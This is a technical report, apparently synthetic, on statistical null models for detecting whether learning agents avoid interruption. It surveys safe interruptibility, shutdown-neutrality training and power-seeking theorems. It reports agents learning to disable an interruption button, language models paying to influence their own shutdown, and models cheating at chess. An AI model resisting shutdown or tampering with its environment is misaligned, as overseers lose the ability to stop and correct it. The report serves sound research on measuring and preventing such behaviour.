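# Random-walk baselines for detecting whether an agent avoids interruption

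## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

A random-walk baseline is a prediction of how an agent would move if the prospect of being stopped did not influence its behaviour. Researchers need this prediction to tell whether an agent, such as a robot or a program that learns a game, avoids interruption. The simplest case is a cart on a straight track. An operator stops the cart whenever it moves more than one unit to the right of the centre, and over many runs the cart spends most of its time on the left. The question is whether the cart is avoiding the stop.

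A cart that spends more of its time on the left may be avoiding interruption. But a cart that moved at random would also spend more of its time on the left, because a run ends if the cart strays one unit to the right but continues if it strays one unit to the left. Before we can infer avoidance from the cart's position, we have to calculate how much a randomly moving cart would favor the left.

The example comes from a small experiment in early 2017, described in Möhn's *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*. Möhn trained two standard learning programs to balance a pole on a cart, with and without a stop at one unit to the right, and recorded where the cart went. Möhn first reported a clear effect of the interruptions but dropped that claim in the revised version. In a forum discussion of the work, a commenter asked how much time the cart should in theory spend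 on each side, and suggested a rough calculation that treats the movement as "just Brownian motion that gets interrupted early if it hits +1". The commenter expected the answer to be fairly easy to get, and for Brownian motion it is, but it is much harder to determine whether that answer applies to a cart that has learned to balance a pole.

### Learning agents

Pole-balancing is a standard exercise for learning programs. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the reference page for the task, the agent has two actions, pushing the cart left and pushing it right. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose between them in each situation, such as "push towards the side on which the pole is leaning". An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an ending, whether by success, failure, time limit or interruption. In Cart Pole, an episode starts with the pole almost upright and the cart within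 0.05 units of the centre. It ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

*Reward* is the score the task gives for each step. The cart earns +1 for every step, so a full episode is worth 500, and an agent stopped at step 120 misses out on up to 380 more points. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent improves its policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Möhn's learners typically scored around ten in the first few episodes of training and then climbed to 500.

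The two learning methods in the experiment differ only in which next action they use to update their estimates. *Q-learning* estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, even if the agent then takes a different one. On a grid where the shortest way to a goal runs along the edge of a cliff, and where the agent moves at random one time in ten, Q-learning learns the path along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls off. *Sarsa* instead uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimates include the effect of the agent's random moves. On the same grid, it learns a longer path, well back from the cliff. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, therefore classes Sarsa as "on-policy",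 because it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, and Q-learning as "off-policy".

Reward also gives a learner something like a motive to avoid interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, an operator shuts it down and carries it indoors, which earns it nothing. The operator only wants to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns lower the average reward for going outside, which makes the robot more likely to learn to stay in and sort boxes. Orseau and Armstrong warn that, in the long run, such an agent could even learn to disable the button that stops it.

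We therefore have good theoretical reason to expect some learners to avoid interruption, and that expectation may lead us to read avoidance into the behavior of any cart that keeps to the left.

### Random walks and boundaries

A *simple random walk* moves one step right or left on each toss of a fair coin. After 100 tosses, the walker's average position is still the starting point, but its typical distance from there (the root mean square) is 10 steps, the square root of 100. If the steps become ten times shorter and the tosses a hundred times more frequent, the typical distance after a given time stays the same, while the path looks smoother from afar and more jagged close up. *Brownian motion* is the limit as the steps keep shrinking in this way. By Donsker's theorem, every walk with independent, identically distributed steps that average zero and have finite variance approaches the same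 limit after suitable rescaling, so one formula for Brownian motion can approximate many walks with quite different steps. A rolling cart's steps are not independent, at least over short times, because a cart moving right at one instant is very probably still moving right at the next.

A *Markov chain* is a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. The coin-tosser's position is a Markov chain, but the cart's position alone is not, because where the cart goes next also depends on its velocity and on the pole. The cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity together form a Markov chain as long as the policy stays fixed. While the agent is still learning, its policy changes, so those four numbers alone no longer determine the probabilities of the next state.

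The rest of this report uses two measurements. *Occupancy* is the amount or share of time that a process spends in a region, and a *first-passage time* is the time at which it first reaches a given boundary. If a walker's successive positions are 0, −1, −2, −1, 0 and +1, its occupancy of the left side is three positions out of six, and its first-passage time to +1 is five steps. In *A First Look at First-Passage Processes*, Redner (2022) distinguishes the corresponding probabilities because a walk can be at a site any number of times but can reach it for the first time only once.

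In Redner's opening example, an investor buys a share at $100. Each day the price rises or falls by $1 with equal probability. The investor sells if the price reaches $200, and the company is bankrupt if it reaches $0. Both prices are *absorbing boundaries*, at which the process ends. The chance of doubling the money is one half because the starting price is equally far from both boundaries. A *reflecting boundary* turns the process back without ending it.

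With the stop in place, the cart's track has absorbing boundaries at +1 and −2.4, where the episode ends. The cart starts near zero, so it has about 2.4 units of room on the left and 1 on the right. A cart moving at random would therefore spend more of its time on the left, even if the agent had learned nothing. It would spend an even larger share there if a buffer at −2.4 bounced it back instead of ending the episode.

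### Null models and p-values

A *null model* is an explicit model of how an agent would behave if the effect under test were absent. Suppose a walker takes ten steps and eight go left. If the null model is that a fair coin flip decides each step, the chance of eight or more left steps is 56 in 1,024, or about 5.5%. This is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null model is true, not the probability that the null model is true.

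The p-value also depends on the model as much as on the data. If the walker tosses its coin only once for every two steps, and takes both steps in the same direction, then eight or more steps to the left require at least four tails in five tosses. The chance of that is 6 in 32, or about 19%. The same ten steps that looked mildly suspicious are now ordinary, although the walker is no more inclined to go left than before.

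Research on animal behaviour has gone badly wrong because it lacked a null model. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers noted down the most impressive signs, such as "water bird" from the chimpanzee Washoe when she saw a swan, but did not estimate how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between a chimpanzee named Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unwittingly prompting the signs. He also suggested that the animals may have signed more or less at random until they got a treat.

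Summerfield and colleagues see the same gap in recent studies of whether AI systems covertly pursue their own goals. Many of these studies report that a model sometimes departs from ideal conduct. The researchers object that "perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis", since random variation in a model's inputs and outputs will produce some lapses without any ill intent. For the cart, the equivalent of perfect behaviour is an even split between left and right, which is an equally poor null hypothesis.

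### From behaviour to avoidance

An observer would need a four-step argument to conclude from the cart's position that the agent is avoiding interruption. Here, an *indifferent agent* is one whose behaviour is not affected by the prospect of interruption, and the *interruption boundary* is the edge of the region where a stop happens or may happen.

1. An indifferent agent would produce a statistic with a known distribution, D.
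2. The observed statistic is improbable under D.
3. Nothing but avoidance would push the statistic that way.
4. So the agent avoids interruption.

For the cart, the statistic might be the share of time it spends on the left, and D might be the spread of shares that a Brownian cart with a stop at +1 would produce. Each step can fail in a different way.

The claim that D is known assumes an agreed meaning of "indifferent", but the word has several. For Orseau and Armstrong, a safely interruptible agent should come to act as if no one would ever interrupt it again, which is not the same as ignoring interruptions from the start. The claim also assumes a fair description of how an indifferent agent moves. A cart with momentum, under a policy that balances a pole, does not move left or right independently at random at each step. The way time is counted also matters, because an uninterrupted cart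 can cross +1 and later return, and counting after its return credits it with time that an interrupted cart could not accumulate. Möhn therefore discards everything after the first crossing, in the uninterrupted runs too, but expects this to cause a slight surplus on the left.

Möhn's approach suggests that D can also be measured, using a *matched control* in place of a formula. A matched control is an agent trained and measured in the same way but without interruption. This avoids having to describe the cart's motion mathematically, but the two agents may differ in more than the interruptions.

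Improbability under D, the claim of step 2, depends partly on counting the evidence correctly. Möhn planned at least 156 rounds of training for each combination of learner and track, each with 200 episodes of up to 500 steps. In 156 rounds, that gives up to 15.6 million recorded positions, but the learner starts from scratch only 156 times. Neighbouring positions in an episode are nearly identical, and successive episodes in a round share most of what the agent has learned. Treating the positions as independent observations would make almost any difference appear statistically significant, including differences that vanish or change sign when the experiment is run again. The choice of statistic also matters, because a researcher who tries ten independent statistics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of at least one.

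An observer is most likely to overlook a mundane explanation at step 3, the claim that only avoidance would push the statistic that way. In the first version of the experiment, the program chose action 0 whenever the two actions had equal estimated values, and Gymnasium lists action 0 as the push to the left. Möhn found that this rule produced lopsided movement and replaced it with a random choice. Learners often lean to one side even with no stop on the track, which Möhn called "baseline bias" in *Outdated*, the first version of the report. Interruptions can also change what an agent experiences, and so what it learns, apart from any reward it loses by being stopped.

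The same mistake occurs with far more capable systems. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a report that AI models cheat at chess by tampering with the game. The report's definition of a "hack" also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might equally have played a bad move.

A small p-value is evidence against D, but D is only one account of an agent that does not avoid interruption, and a different account might fit the data well. People will also disagree about what counts as avoidance in the sense that worries them. For example, a cart may keep left merely because its estimates assign less future reward to positions near +1, much as Sarsa stays away from the cliff. With few independent training runs, a large p-value is weak evidence that an agent does not avoid interruption, because an agent that does avoid the boundary can easily produce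 a statistic that would be unremarkable under D.

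## What it means to be indifferent to interruption

To decide whether an agent avoids interruption, an observer compares it with an agent that is indifferent to interruption. At least four quite different agents could play that part:

- The *random mover* picks every action with equal probability.
- The *safely interruptible agent* pursues its task as if no one would ever interrupt it again.
- The *neutral agent* has no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown, so it chooses between them at random.
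- The *random-goal agent* pursues some goal competently, but the observer does not know which goal and treats it as a random draw.

The observer is indifferent between the random-goal agent's possible goals, but the agent is not indifferent to interruption, because most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown.

### The random mover

Nothing influences the random mover's choices, including the prospect of interruption. The map and the starting point are enough to calculate where it will tend to go, as the next three sections do. Its weakness as a baseline is that its task doesn't influence its choices either. When the task is to balance a pole on a cart, a random mover soon drops the pole, so any agent that has learned to balance it will move differently, whether or not that agent avoids interruption.

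### The safely interruptible agent

Orseau and Armstrong wanted a standard for agents that are good at their tasks. If their warehouse robot counts the rain shutdowns as part of the job, a trip outside is worth 0.5 on average and sorting boxes is worth 0.6, so the robot should stay inside. It should go outside if it doesn't count the shutdowns.

Their solution starts by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own actions, not as an event in its environment. An interruption scheme has three parts. The function *I* gives the probability with which each situation calls for an interruption. The number θ, between 0 and 1, scales that probability down. The interruption policy, π-INT, takes over when an interruption happens, and might make a robot step back from a cliff or stop moving. If the agent's own policy is π, the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *s*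 becomes

θ · I(s) · π-INT(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s)

If *I* is 1 at the cliff edge and θ is 0.9, the robot there follows the interruption policy 90% of the time and its own policy the rest of the time.

Suppose that, at any point while an agent is learning under interruptions, the interruptions stopped for good. The agent is safely interruptible if the gap between the reward its learned policy would collect from then on and the reward the best possible policy would collect from the same situation shrinks to zero as learning goes on. This has to hold for any choice of *I* and any interruption policy, with some schedule on which θ rises to 1. Interruptions may therefore distort what the agent learns for a while, as long as the distortion fades.

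Q-learning meets this standard. Its updates use the value of the best next action, even when the interruption policy is about to force a worse one. The proof assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, along with bounded rewards and learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate. It also assumes that the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, even as its random choices become rarer.

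θ, the probability that an interruption takes hold, has to approach 1 slowly so that the agent keeps exploring forever. If the operator always stopped the robot at the cliff edge, the robot would never learn what its own actions do there. In one schedule that works, the agent explores with probability 1/√n at the *n*th visit to a situation, and θ is 1 − 1/√n. At the hundredth visit, the agent explores 10% of the time and an interruption fails to take hold 10% of the time, so the chance of an uninterrupted exploratory move is 1%, or 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which is enough to guarantee that the agent never stops making such moves.

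Sarsa fails the standard, and Orseau and Armstrong prove it with a world of two rooms. Each reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier. In the first room, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or cross to the second room for a reward of 1. Crossing back also gives 1, but an interruption in the second room forces an action that gives no reward. Without interruptions, crossing back and forth forever is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If interruptions happen at least half the time in the second room, crossing is worth at most 1.75, while staying in the first room is worth 1.8. Sarsa learns the value of the actions it takes, including forced ones, so it settles in the first room, where no one interrupts it, while Q-learning keeps crossing. A small change fixes Sarsa. After an interruption, it should update on an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

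These proofs describe the limit of endless learning, whereas each of Möhn's learners had 200 episodes. They also don't determine which of several equally good policies an agent will learn. The cart earns +1 per step wherever it is on the track, so without interruptions, balancing the pole half a unit to the left is as good as balancing it 1.5 units to the right. A safely interruptible agent could do either, so the definition doesn't determine how it would divide its time between left and right. An observer would have to estimate that from a matched control.

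### The neutral agent

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, doubt that safe interruptibility is enough. It does not work, they argue, with policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. And removing the reward for avoiding shutdown does not guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown in new situations. They propose to train a particular pattern of preferences, which they call Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. An agent satisfies POST if

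1. it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
2. it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" refers only to behaviour here. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. Thornley and colleagues measure the second condition with a score called Neutrality, the entropy of the agent's distribution over lengths:

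Neutrality(π) = − Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l)

Here *L* is the length of the trajectory under policy π, and the sum runs over all possible lengths. With two possible lengths, the score ranges from 0 bits, for an agent that always gets the same length, to 1 bit, for an agent that gets each half the time. An agent that never presses a button to delay its shutdown scores 0, because it reliably chooses the shorter life. The researchers do not want that either, since an agent that prefers an early shutdown might misbehave to bring one about.

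One might expect the random mover to be perfectly neutral, but it is not. Suppose it stands on an open grid and shutdown comes after two moves, unless it steps on a button that delays shutdown by one move. The button is one cell up and one cell to the right. Of the sixteen possible pairs of moves, only up-right and right-up reach it, so the random mover presses it with probability 1/8. Its entropy is

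(1/8 × 3) + (7/8 × 0.193) = 0.54 bits,

against a maximum of 1. If the button were directly next to the starting cell, the probability would be 1/4 and the score 0.81. The agent is the same in both cases, and only the position of the button has changed. To score 1 on both maps, an agent would have to find the button reliably and then use it exactly half the time, which takes some skill.

Thornley and colleagues respond to the worry that an agent choosing at random between resisting and accepting shutdown would be unsafe. They say the agent would choose this way only when it knows for certain how long each option will last. In the wider world, every option is a lottery over lengths. They argue that POST and some further conditions imply that the agent will never give anything up to shift probability from one length to another in these lotteries.

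Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe a stronger version of this condition, under which the agent acts roughly as if it were certain that it could not affect its chance of shutdown. This differs from safe interruptibility, under which the agent acts as if the chance of shutdown were zero. Suppose a delivery robot can either drop off a parcel now for 2 points or start a long round that earns 3 points, but earns nothing if shutdown comes early. A safely interruptible robot starts the round. A neutral robot, which meets the stronger condition, adds up what each option yields under early and late shutdown, without weighting by probability. It delivers the parcel, because the parcel totals 2 + 2 = 4 and the round totals 0 + 3 = 3.

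### The random-goal agent

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) includes a theorem about agents with unknown goals. Thorstad explains the theorem before criticising it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In the main example, an agent can enter the left room, enter the right room, or shut down. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while each room has several states that the agent can move between.

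A goal assigns a number to every state. If shutdown gets 3 and no other state gets more than 2, the agent shuts down. But if the 3 is swapped with the number of a suitable state in one of the rooms, the agent heads for that room instead. Turner and colleagues considered every way of reassigning the same numbers to the states, and proved that at least as many reassignments lead the agent to enter a given room as lead it to shut down, whatever the numbers are and however heavily the agent discounts the future. This is because the room offers a relabelled copy of everything shutdown offers, plus other options.

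The size of the effect depends on the number of options. Suppose a patient agent can stay permanently in any one of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and the states' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Shutdown is then the best state for only one goal in ten.

Thorstad's main objection is that counting goals does not tell us which goals an agent is likely to have. Someone who helps an old lady across the street may value helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make this person a robber, and adding blackmail and murder as options would create more swaps that lead to crime. These possible swaps don't make the helper more likely to commit a crime, because the helper's values came from upbringing and experience rather than a random draw. The same is true of an agent that learned its values in reasonably well-chosen training.

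Another objection concerns how the states are counted. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, but this would make the number of states irrelevant, and the original argument about shutdown depended on that number.

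A later theorem by Krakovna and Kramár (2023) covers only goals that would have produced the best behaviour in training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem assumes all of these goals are equally likely, as though training had no bearing on new situations. For example, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never come across one.

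These objections seem right about forecasting. The theorem cannot be used to predict how often a particular trained agent will avoid shutdown, and the Dreamland example shows that any rate derived from it would depend on how the modeller had divided up the world. But an observer who already has evidence of avoidance can still learn from the theorem that many ordinary goals would produce avoidance as a by-product. Avoidance alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent values its own survival.

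### Four predictions for one gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test in which these differences show up. An agent has to cross a warehouse, drawn as a grid, to reach a goal. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The direct route passes through a narrow corridor with an interruption tile. When the agent enters the tile, it has a 50% chance of being held there for the rest of the episode, still losing a point per step. A button off the direct route disables the interruption.

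Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps and the button route takes 10. The agent scores 44 half the time and −100 the other half on the direct route, for an average of −28. It always scores 40 on the button route. An agent that maximises its score will therefore press the button every time.

The safely interruptible agent ignores the interruptions, so it compares 44 for the shortest route with 40 for the detour to the button, and never makes the detour. If the button lay on the shortest route, the same agent would press it in every episode, and an observer could mistake that for resistance to interruption.

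The neutral agent's behavior depends on whether the tile stops it every time or only sometimes. Suppose the tile stops it only sometimes and the button leaves a small risk of interruption, so that the agent might or might not be stopped on either route. If it is interrupted, it scores −100 whichever route it took. If it isn't, the detour to the button lowers its score by four points. Pressing the button would mean giving up points to change the odds of shutdown, so the neutral agent does not press it. But if the tile always stopped the agent and the button always prevented this, the agent would be choosing between a shorter and a longer run, and a maximally neutral agent would press the button half the time.

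The random-goal agent has its own values for the cells and ignores the official score. Suppose the map has twelve open cells: the tile, the button, four others on the near side and six beyond the tile. The agent tries to reach the cell it values most and stay there, and each cell is equally likely to be this target. It steps on the button if the target is one of the six cells beyond the tile, because it must cross the tile safely to get there, or if the target is the button. It therefore steps on the button in 7 of 12 cases, or 58%.

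The random mover presses the button only if it reaches it by chance, so how often it does so depends on the layout and the time limit. The 1 in 8 rate in the table is an example carried over from the delay button above.

| Agent | Share of episodes with a button press, if the tile stops the agent half the time | The same, if the tile always stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random mover | depends on the map, for example 1 in 8 | the same or lower |
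| Safely interruptible agent | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral agent | 0% | 50% |
| Random-goal agent | 58% | 58% |
| Score maximiser | 100% | 100% |

An agent that pressed the button in 30% of episodes with the 50% tile would be pressing it suspiciously often compared with the safely interruptible agent, but surprisingly rarely compared with the random-goal agent.

In 2017, Leike and colleagues ran two learning programs on this map: A2C, an on-policy method, and Rainbow, an off-policy method based on Q-learning. They trained each program in 20 runs of a million steps and discarded the worst quarter. A2C learned to use the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts for an off-policy learner.

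The Rainbow result depended on which move the agent learned from. During an interruption, the mechanism replaced the agent's chosen move, left, with a move up, and the researchers had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from the move actually made. A later section covers how this choice of which move to learn from can create avoidance by itself. We would expect any competent score maximiser to use the button as A2C did, so its use of the button is no sign of a separate aversion to being stopped.

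### Training agents to be neutral

None of these standard programs is designed for neutrality, but Cullen and colleagues set out to train agents that are. Their agents collect coins in gridworlds with a button that delays shutdown. In one example, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown time, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4.

The training method discourages the agent from repeating the same length of life. The agent plays the same gridworld 32 times in a row, and in round *i* the reward for a coin of value *c* is

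λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, *m* is the most it could have collected in a life of that length, and λ is a constant below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, suppose the agent has chosen the long life in the first two rounds. In the third round, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while the short life multiplies it by 1.11. The agent cannot see what it chose before, so it cannot simply alternate. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as that length allows. The researchers call this method DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories.

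Usefulness, a score reported alongside Neutrality, is the average share of coins that the agent collects out of those available in a life of the length it chose. An agent that presses the button half the time and always takes the best coin it can reach has a Usefulness of 1.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 unseen ones, using two policy gradient methods, PPO and A2C. Agents with an ordinary reward for coins had a Neutrality of 0 with both methods, and a Usefulness of 0.67 with PPO and 0.64 with A2C. With DReST, Neutrality rose to 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, and Usefulness rose to 0.74 with both. The researchers had not expected the gain in Usefulness, and suggest that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training maps too closely.

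An agent with a Neutrality of 0.75 in every gridworld would choose one length about 79% of the time and the other 21%, which is less balanced than the score sounds. The score also doesn't show which length the agent favours. Beating an ordinary agent's score of 0 is easy, since a random mover can reach 0.54 or 0.81 without any training. The DReST agents differ from random movers because they combine high Neutrality with high Usefulness, whereas a random mover would miss most of the coins.

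The researchers also tested language models. They found that the order of the options had partly driven some of their earlier results, so in October 2026 they published a revised version with four larger models and randomised orders. Each question describes a task scored from 0 to 10 and lets the model choose when it will be shut down. For example, the model might choose among analyses scoring 5 or 3 with shutdown after 50,000 steps, and analyses scoring 9 or 7 with shutdown after 100,000. A neutral and useful model would choose at random between the 5 and the 9, and never take the 3 or the 7. After DReST training, all four models had a Usefulness of at least 0.99.

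The researchers used a second set of questions to test whether the models would accept lower scores at each shutdown time in order to influence when shutdown happened. In one, a model has a 65% chance of early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of late shutdown, with a score of 9. It can write a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the time this takes lowers its score to 1 if shutdown is early and 7 if it is late. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, even though the score is two points lower at either shutdown time. A model that maximises its expected score would write the script, and a neutral one would not. The researchers added a further set in which influencing shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

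| Model | Neutrality: ordinary reward, then DReST | Pays to influence shutdown: ordinary reward, then DReST | The same, where the gain is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03, 0.80 | 87%, 68% | 71%, 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02, 0.76 | 98%, 93% | 91%, 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06, 0.65 | 86%, 66% | 76%, 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04, 0.88 | 94%, 75% | 93%, 71% |

The Neutrality scores are estimates from eight answers per question, so few that even a fair coin would average only about 0.90. Of the four models, only gpt-oss-20b comes close to that.

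The results on paying are harder to interpret. A perfectly neutral model would pay 0% of the time, a score maximiser 100%, and a model that picked at random between the two options 50%. Since DReST rewards random choice, it might have pushed the models towards 50% without making them any more neutral. Two findings count against this. Qwen and Granite fell below 50% on the small-gain questions, though Granite only just. And the DReST models still chose to influence shutdown 95% to 100% of the time when doing so improved the score for at least one shutdown time and worsened it for neither, whereas random choice would give about 50%. So the training does seem to have moved the models towards neutrality, but on the main test all four still paid in about two-thirds of their answers or more.

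Thorstad also objects that a neutral agent can collect less than it otherwise would. In the example with coins worth 2 and 4, a neutral agent collects 3 on average, while an agent that always presses the button collects 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100, and the neutral agent would still have a perfect Usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of Usefulness differs from the everyday meaning of the word.

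### Which agent suits which test

The random mover is the right comparison for testing whether the shape of the track alone can explain a pattern. It suits untrained agents and the earliest episodes of training. A skilled agent may differ from the random mover only because of its skill.

To test whether interruptions have changed what an agent learned, as Möhn's experiment set out to do, an observer should compare the agent with the safely interruptible agent. The observer can work out what the safely interruptible agent would do if the task has one clearly best route, as in the warehouse gridworld, but needs a matched control if many policies are equally good, as on the cart's track.

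The neutral agent is suited to tests that offer an explicit choice about shutdown, such as a button or a script with a known penalty. It can't help us judge how long a cart spends on each side, because an agent can be indifferent to how long it runs without spending equal time on the left and the right.

The random-goal agent is useful for testing the claim that a system avoids shutdown because it has a special drive to survive. Supporting that claim requires evidence that the system avoids shutdown more than an agent with an ordinary goal would. But researchers should not use the random-goal agent to generate the null distribution for a p-value, because its predictions depend on how the modeller counts states.

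The most relevant comparison for the cart is the safely interruptible agent, but no formula gives that agent's position on the track. Calculating the random mover's position shows how much the stop at +1 would skew positions to the left without any learning.

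## How much time a random walker spends on each side

On average, a Brownian walker on the cart's track spends 2.4 times as long on the left as on the right, which answers the commenter's question under *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*. This figure is the ratio of the room on the left to the room on the right. It is an average over many runs, and it assumes that there is no time limit and that the left end of the track also ends the run. Changing any of these conditions can change the answer a lot.

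The general formulas below are standard. The figures for the cart are our own calculations from them.

### Deriving the average times

The walker starts at 0, and the run ends when it reaches *a* < 0 on the left or *b* > 0 on the right. We choose the unit of time so that a walker without boundaries would typically be one track unit from its start after one time unit. If the walker diffused twice as fast, every time below would halve and the ratios would stay the same.

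Let p(x, t) be the probability density for finding the walker at position *x* at time *t*, with finished runs counting as zero. Adding up this density over all times gives the expected time that the walker spends near *x*:

G(x) = ∫ p(x, t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

Mathematicians call G a *Green's function*. Randon-Furling and Redner (2018) point out in *Residence Time Near an Absorbing Set* that calculating p on a finite track takes an infinite series, but we can find G without that series.

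1. The density p obeys the diffusion equation, ∂p/∂t = ½ ∂²p/∂x². Probability flows from crowded places to emptier ones, at a rate equal to half the slope of p.
2. Integrate both sides over all time. The left side becomes the final density minus the initial density. The final density is zero, because every run ends eventually, and the initial density is zero everywhere except at the starting point. So G″ = 0 everywhere except at 0, which means that G is a straight line on each side of the start.
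3. G is zero at *a* and at *b*, because the walker spends no time at a point where its run ends. G therefore has the shape of a tent, with its peak at 0 and its feet at the two edges.
4. To find the height of the peak, H, note that exactly one walker enters at 0 and it must leave at one edge or the other. The total flow to the left is half the slope on that side, or ½ · H/|a|, and the total flow to the right is ½ · H/b. These add up to 1, so H = 2|a|b/(b − a).
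5. The expected time on each side is the area of a triangle. On the left it is ½ · |a| · H, and on the right ½ · b · H.

This gives

time on the left = ba²/(b − a)

time on the right = |a|b²/(b − a)

left ÷ right = |a|/b

The two triangles have the same height, so their areas are proportional to their bases. The two times sum to |a|b, which agrees with Redner's formula for the average time a walker takes to leave an interval.

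### The cart's track

With a = −2.4 and b = 1, the walker spends an average of 5.76/3.4 = 1.69 time units on the left and 2.4/3.4 = 0.71 on the right. A large number of walkers therefore spend 71% of their combined time on the left, although each is equally likely to step either way.

A coin-tossing walker gives nearly the same result. If each step is 0.2 units long, the left edge is 12 steps away and the right edge is 5. The average run lasts 60 steps, with 38.8 of the recorded positions on the left, 14.1 on the right and 7.1 exactly at the start. The ratio of left to right is 2.4 if we split the visits to the start evenly between the two sides, and 2.75 if we leave them out. This choice makes a noticeable difference because the steps are so coarse.

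The exact starting point, which varies by up to 0.05 units on either side of the centre, matters less. The ratio would be 2.57 if every run started at the left end of that range and 2.24 if every run started at the right, but over many starts the differences cancel and the ratio averages 2.4.

The choice of which positions to count makes a bigger difference. Möhn mentions that the first version of the cart experiment did not count time steps to the left of −1. A walker spends 1.12 time units between −1 and 0, so on that count the ratio is 1.12/0.71 = 1.58. Counting an equal width on both sides removes only part of the bias from the uneven track, because a walker that goes past −1 can come back and be counted again, whereas one that reaches +1 never comes back.

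The tent also gives an average position. The centre of mass of a triangle is the average of its three corners, and the corners of the tent are at *a*, 0 and *b*, so

mean position = (a + b)/3 = −0.47

The variance of a triangular distribution with its peak at 0 is (a² + b² + |a|b)/18. For the cart, this gives a variance of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.71. These are averages over time, pooled across runs, so they describe the same kind of quantity as the means Möhn recorded for the two interrupted learners, −0.12 and −0.16. The learners stayed much closer to the centre than a random walker would.

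The baseline also depends on whether we pool the time from all runs or average each run's share. A Brownian walker on this track spends 71% of the pooled time on the left, but the average of its left-side shares is only about 53%. Many runs are short and end at +1 after a fairly even mixture of left and right. The long runs tend to be the ones that wandered far to the left, and they contribute most of the pooled time but count no more than any other run in the average of shares. An experimenter who got 71% by averaging over runs and compared it with the pooled baseline would conclude that nothing unusual had happened, even though the cart had been on the left far more than a random walker.

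### What the edges do

The left edge of the standard track is an absorbing boundary, but many other environments have walls. If the left edge turned the walker back instead, every run would end at +1. There would be no net flow to the left, so G would be flat on that side. All the flow would go to the right, so G would have a slope of 2 there and a peak of height 2b. The walker would spend 2|a|b = 4.8 time units on the left and b² = 1 on the right, doubling the ratio to 4.8.

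With no left edge, G is again flat on the left at a height of 2b, but the flat part now continues forever. Randon-Furling and Redner derive this result for a walker with a single absorbing boundary. On average, the walker spends as much time near a point a thousand units to the left as near a point one unit to the left. The expected time on the left is the sum of infinitely many equal contributions, so it is infinite.

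| Left edge | Time on the left | Time on the right | Ratio | Ratio between −1 and 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the run | 1.69 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 1.58 |
| Turns the walker back | 4.8 | 1 | 4.8 | 2 |
| None | infinite | 1 | infinite | 2 |

The walker is certain to reach +1 eventually, and half of all walkers get there within about 2.2 time units. The average time is still infinite, because a few runs go so far to the left, and take so long to return, that they dominate it.

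Randon-Furling and Redner saw the effect of these rare runs in simulations of coin-tossing walkers. The average number of visits settled for points near the boundary but was erratic further out. They estimate that if 25,000 walkers start one step from the boundary, only about 100 get as far as 250 steps away. An experimenter who measured the average time spent on the left of an open track would therefore not get a stable number. The average would tend to rise gradually as more runs finished, with sudden jumps after exceptionally long ones.

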